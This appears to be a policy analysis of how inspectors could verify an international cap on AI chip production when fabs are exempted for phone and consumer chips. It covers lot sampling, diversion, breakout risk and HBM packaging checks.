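The draft has two gaps that matter for an exemption. First, it lets the Executive Council limit annual production of AI chips so that no country builds up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout, but a fab making only phone chips would comply with the limit and still have that capacity. Second, moving AI chipmaking equipment between members would need the Council's unanimous approval, while equipment for other chips could move freely. A country could therefore buy EUV scanners for a phone-chip fab under the looser rule. The annex could easily prevent this by classing every EUV scanner as AI equipment.

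A complete ban on new AI chips would still need an exemption for consumer chips. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors would have to confirm that working fabs were making only other chips. Barnett and colleagues expect rival states to verify a moratorium on cutting-edge chips "with ease." That is plausible if the fabs close, since satellites and electricity use would show whether they had, but much less plausible if the same fabs keep making phone processors. In their own ratings, Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to verifying that a fab has shut down, but they expect inspections for chip numbers or authorized designs to take significant effort.

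Other papers mostly describe ways to measure how much a fab makes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on its output. Baker adds instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials, and monitoring of everything that leaves the site. These methods would catch an operator who under-reports production, but an operator who diverts exempt capacity can report the right number of wafers and lie only about which chips are on them. Wasil and colleagues also propose examining sample chips partway through production to confirm that they contain required control mechanisms. Inspectors could use the same samples to check for AI chips.

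In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two proposals have a production cap and three others include fab inspections, and none has both. The two with caps would also track chip production, which narrows the gap slightly, and Scher and colleagues would start that tracking in the fab. But nobody in the comparison has worked out how inspectors would enforce a cap in a fab that also makes exempt chips.

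Recent campaigns aimed at ASML seek to restrict buyers instead of products. PauseAI (2025), a campaign group, wants ASML to supply only companies that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent verification and require the same of their business customers. According to van Gerven, the Maheshwari and Barten proposal mainly targets Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Rules like these don't require a definition of a consumer chip. But a foundry that refused the conditions would lose access to new scanners for its phone customers as well as its AI customers.

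### Mislabeled lots

The simplest way to cheat is to start AI wafers and record them as phone wafers. Suppose an agreement exempts 437,000 wafers a year, SemiAnalysis's estimate of phone makers' N3 wafers in 2026. At 25 wafers per lot, that is about 17,500 lots. Inspectors pick some at random, take a wafer from each and compare its pattern with the declared product. If a share f of the lots contains AI chips, the number of lots they must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

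n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The table applies this to three levels of diversion. It assumes about 6.4 Rubins per wafer, as SemiAnalysis's figures imply, and no packaging or memory limits.

| Share of lots diverted | Lots diverted per year | Rubin GPUs they could yield | Lots to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 874 | About 140,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 175 | About 28,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 17 | About 2,800 | 2,995 |

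Checking 299 lots a year is a small workload, at fewer than six a week. Raising the number to 2,995 would add much less benefit, because a country that diverted 0.1% of the lots would gain only about 2,800 GPUs in a world with some 20 million AI chips.

These results assume that the test never errs, that inspectors choose at random from all the lots, and that the fab spreads its diversion evenly over the year. If the test missed one AI lot in five, inspectors would need only about a quarter more checks (74 instead of 59, or 373 instead of 299). False alarms could be more of a nuisance. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine consumer lots would produce about three false alarms in 299 checks, and inspectors would have to examine those lots more closely to clear them.

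Random choice is harder to guarantee. If the fab keeps its AI lots off the list that inspectors choose from, inspectors won't find them however many lots they check. Baker's production measurements would help, because inspectors could compare the number of wafers the machines had exposed with the number on the list. Inspectors would also need to announce each choice at the last moment and go to the lot immediately, before anyone could swap it.

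Uneven diversion matters only if inspectors visit rarely. In the 5% case, a fab that started nothing else could print all 874 AI lots in under three weeks, and those lots would be in the line for less than 13 weeks. Inspectors who checked 59 lots on one random day each year would therefore have at most a 24% chance of visiting while any AI lots were there. If they checked five lots every month instead, they would have about a 95% chance of finding an AI lot, because at least two visits would fall while AI lots were in the line, and for about seven weeks those lots would make up about a quarter of everything in it.

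Inspectors would also want to find the diversion before the AI wafers leave the fab. With 59 checks a year and a steady 5% diversion, they would first find a diverted lot after about four months on average, weeks after the earliest AI wafers were finished. With 299 checks a year, each made about two weeks after a lot starts, they would examine about 46 lots before the first AI wafers were finished and have a 91% chance of finding at least one diverted lot. Two weeks may be too early to see much of a chip's wiring, but the outlines of the dies should already be visible.

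How much an inspection exposes trade secrets depends on how closely inspectors look. Measuring die size reveals little and is enough to catch a large AI die, but it could miss an accelerator built from chiplets. Detecting one would take a detailed image of the circuits, which the chip's designer would want to protect. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only limited access. For instance, a sealed instrument could compare the wafer with a stored reference image and report only whether they match.

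If a phone chip is already on sale, inspectors can buy the phone and photograph the die, as chip analysts already do, instead of getting the reference image from the designer. New models are harder to check because their wafers go through the fab months before the phone reaches shops. The fab could keep images of those wafers under seal, and inspectors could compare them with the phone after its launch. This would protect the design, but the result might come too late to stop AI wafers from leaving the fab.

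Inspectors could also check finished wafers as they leave the fab. By then the upper metal layers hide most of the circuitry, so inspectors would see less of the design, and die size is easy to measure. This check comes at the end of the ten-week cycle but before packaging.

### AI chips sold as consumer products

Even if a fab labels every lot correctly, it can undermine the cap if the consumer chips are also useful for AI. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has more than 40% of an H100's total processing performance (TPP). A government could also encourage a local company to design a "desktop processor" with far more AI circuitry than desktop users need.

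Inspectors could buy such products, test them and take them apart. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar for an agreement that restricts research on better AI chips. Foundries can see much of a chip's design, and outside laboratories can examine the finished chips, so inspectors could monitor whether the world's chips were improving in restricted ways. The paper also proposes working with the three main suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. To design a chip that a foundry can make, a designer needs a kit of data specific to the foundry's process, so the foundry and the software companies could notice a suspicious design long before production.

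Testing works best on products already on sale, and it reveals few secrets because any competitor can buy them too. Inspecting the layout before launch would require much more disclosure. The test should measure the die with all limits removed.

Testing one product doesn't show where the others went, so inspectors would also have to compare the number of chips made with the number sold. At about 560 flawless phone dies per wafer, 437,000 wafers would yield about 245 million processors. A 5% diversion would leave about 12 million of them missing from phones or warehouses. But phone makers hold stock, yields vary, and some chips go to repairs and unsold models. If these factors make the accounts uncertain by 10%, inspectors won't be able to distinguish a 5% diversion from ordinary discrepancies.

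Inspectors can partly deal with large groups of gaming cards after they are sold. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power, which takes three RTX 5090s. A data center with 38 of the cards would need to be in a monitored facility. These rules should deter most companies, but they would do less to stop a government that bought the cards through many small orders and hid the data center.

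A simpler option is to exclude the most powerful gaming chips from the exemption and count them toward the AI cap. Gamers would pay more or wait longer for top-end cards, but phones and ordinary laptops would be unaffected.

### Consumer orders that reserve too much capacity

Phone companies could order more wafers than they expect to sell, on their own initiative or because a government asked them to. The fab would then have a reason to keep extra scanners, staff and materials ready under the exemption. If the companies later canceled the extra orders, the fab could use that capacity for AI chips.

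Even honest customers overstate their needs. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." Each ambitious customer may be counting on sales that its competitors also expect to win. TSMC therefore assesses total demand itself before it spends on new capacity, though Wei admitted that the assessment might be wrong.

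TSMC also looks beyond its direct customers. Wei said it was checking the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory. An inspector could similarly check consumer chips by looking at phone assembly plants, stocks of unsold phones and shop sales. It is encouraging that TSMC already considers this kind of checking worth the expense.

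But TSMC's motive would change under a cap. It currently wants to avoid building capacity that its customers won't use. If consumer orders were the only way to justify more EUV scanners, a foundry might be happy to accept inflated ones. Someone other than the foundry would therefore have to check the orders, or the check would at least have to use the customers' own records.

Sales data would reveal large, lasting over-ordering within a few quarters, but couldn't prove that a smaller excess was deliberate. Phone companies' sales plans for 2026 looked more than 10% too high by March, so a company could over-order by that much in good faith. A tenth of 437,000 wafers is 43,700, enough for about 280,000 Rubins. An agreement could limit over-ordering by basing each company's exempt wafers on its recent sales and taking away any it doesn't use. It could also require the fab to leave canceled wafers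 unmade instead of offering them to AI customers.

This check would expose more business secrets than the others, even though inspectors wouldn't see any chip designs. Order forecasts can reveal when a company will launch a phone, how many it expects to sell and which supplier it is leaving. An independent auditor could see every company's forecasts and give the inspectors only the totals. The companies would have to trust the auditor, and a new phone maker with no sales history would need a special allowance.

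### Breakout

If a government left the agreement and used all 437,000 phone wafers for AI, it could make about 2.8 million Rubin GPUs a year, or 6 million TPU v7s, ignoring packaging and memory limits. Because of the ten-week cycle time, the fab would have finished wafers for only about 860,000 Rubins after six months and about 2.3 million after a year. A country that already had the supporting CPUs and switches might get more than twice as many GPUs from the same wafers.

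Sampling does nothing to prevent this. Until the government leaves the agreement, it hasn't diverted any lots, so f is zero and so is the chance of finding an AI lot, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Inspectors could examine all 17,500 lots and correctly report that every one contained phone chips. After the government leaves, it can send the inspectors home.

Inspectors can instead look for preparations to make AI chips. At a fab with no permission to make accelerators, a full set of accelerator masks or trial wafers of a new AI design would be suspicious. At a fab with a legal AI quota, masks aren't evidence of cheating because the fab needs them anyway. A stockpile of HBM may be a better warning sign there. Each Rubin uses eight stacks, so 2.8 million Rubins would need about 22 million, and a country without its own HBM supply would have to stockpile them in advance.

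These checks could reveal more secrets than lot sampling because inspectors would need a list of the fab's masks and recent tape-outs, including those for unreleased products. To limit this, the list could use code numbers, and inspectors could open a few entries at random. A determined government could also store the masks elsewhere.

Other governments could try to stop the fab before it finished its first AI wafers. PauseAI reports that ASML has installed remote shutdown capabilities in its machines. If they work, the Dutch government could try to have the scanners switched off, though a country planning a breakout would probably disconnect them first. ASML could also stop supplying parts and engineers, but that would take longer to take effect.

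Scher and colleagues accept some breakout risk. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement make dismantling unnecessary. Their argument is mostly about AI chips that inspectors can watch in known data centers. It is weaker for production lines that make phone chips, because the AI chips those lines would make in a breakout don't exist yet and nobody can guard them beforehand.

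### Inspections, quotas and packaging checks

Governments could exempt consumer chips but inspect production lots, cap all chip production and reserve a share for consumer chips, or leave phone-chip production lines alone and check for AI chips at packaging.

Inspections with an exemption work best where a breakout is unlikely, for example in a country that depends on the other members for its security and trade. About 300 lot checks a year would make it risky to divert even 1% of the phone wafers, and phone companies could order as many chips as they could sell. The main drawback would be the access inspectors would need. But the exempt capacity could keep growing, and at 25% a year, the rate TSMC once showed for N3 and N5 capacity combined, it would rise from 437,000 wafers to about 850,000 in three years. A breakout could then yield about 5.5 million Rubins a year instead of 2.8 million.

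A total cap with a reserved consumer quota would stop that growth. The agreement would limit all wafers on a process and set aside a fixed number that only consumer chips could use. Inspectors could enforce the total with instruments on the scanners, which wouldn't reveal any designs, but they would still need lot checks to confirm that the reserved wafers went to consumer chips. The quota would also protect phone buyers, because under a total cap alone, AI companies could outbid phone makers for most of the wafers.

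The quota is strongest if it is low enough that governments could tolerate a breakout. To keep a breakout from phone lines below 1 million Rubins a year, the quota would have to be about 156,000 wafers. That is enough for roughly 87 million phone processors, compared with 245 million from the full 437,000 wafers. Phone makers could move some models to the older N5 process, but AI chips can use N5 too, so it would also need a cap. Most governments would probably choose a higher quota and accept more risk. They would also have to decide which companies got the wafers, and every phone maker would have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

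A packaging check would burden phone companies the least. Inspectors would monitor HBM suppliers and the plants that join HBM to processors, but not phone production lines. Scher and colleagues suggest HBM production as one of the first things to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring feasible because few companies make HBM or do this kind of packaging. Those companies would have to disclose their output and customers, but phone designers would not have to reveal their chip layouts.

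The exemption works best if the agreement limits the amount of HBM as well as checking where it goes. Suppose the permitted AI chips need 8 million stacks a year, enough for 1 million Rubins, and memory makers can't produce more. A government that broke out of the agreement could print wafers for 2.8 million additional Rubins but would have no memory for them. The limit is especially effective if the HBM plants are in other countries, because the government can't order them to supply it. South Korea would be a harder case, since Samsung makes both advanced processors and HBM there.

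However, the packaging check has weaknesses that lot inspections don't share. It misses accelerators that work without HBM, such as Groq's, and wafers that a country stores until it leaves the agreement. Memory makers could also switch capacity from phone and PC memory to HBM, just as chipmakers could move scanner time from consumer chips to AI chips. Governments would therefore have to limit the machines that stack and test HBM, which phone memory mostly doesn't need.

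Lot checks are the most direct remedy for ordinary diversion because they can find AI wafers before the fab finishes them. A limit on HBM and packaging is the better first choice against breakout because it affects phone buyers very little. A tight consumer quota would also work against accelerators without HBM, but it would burden consumers every year, even if no country ever broke out.
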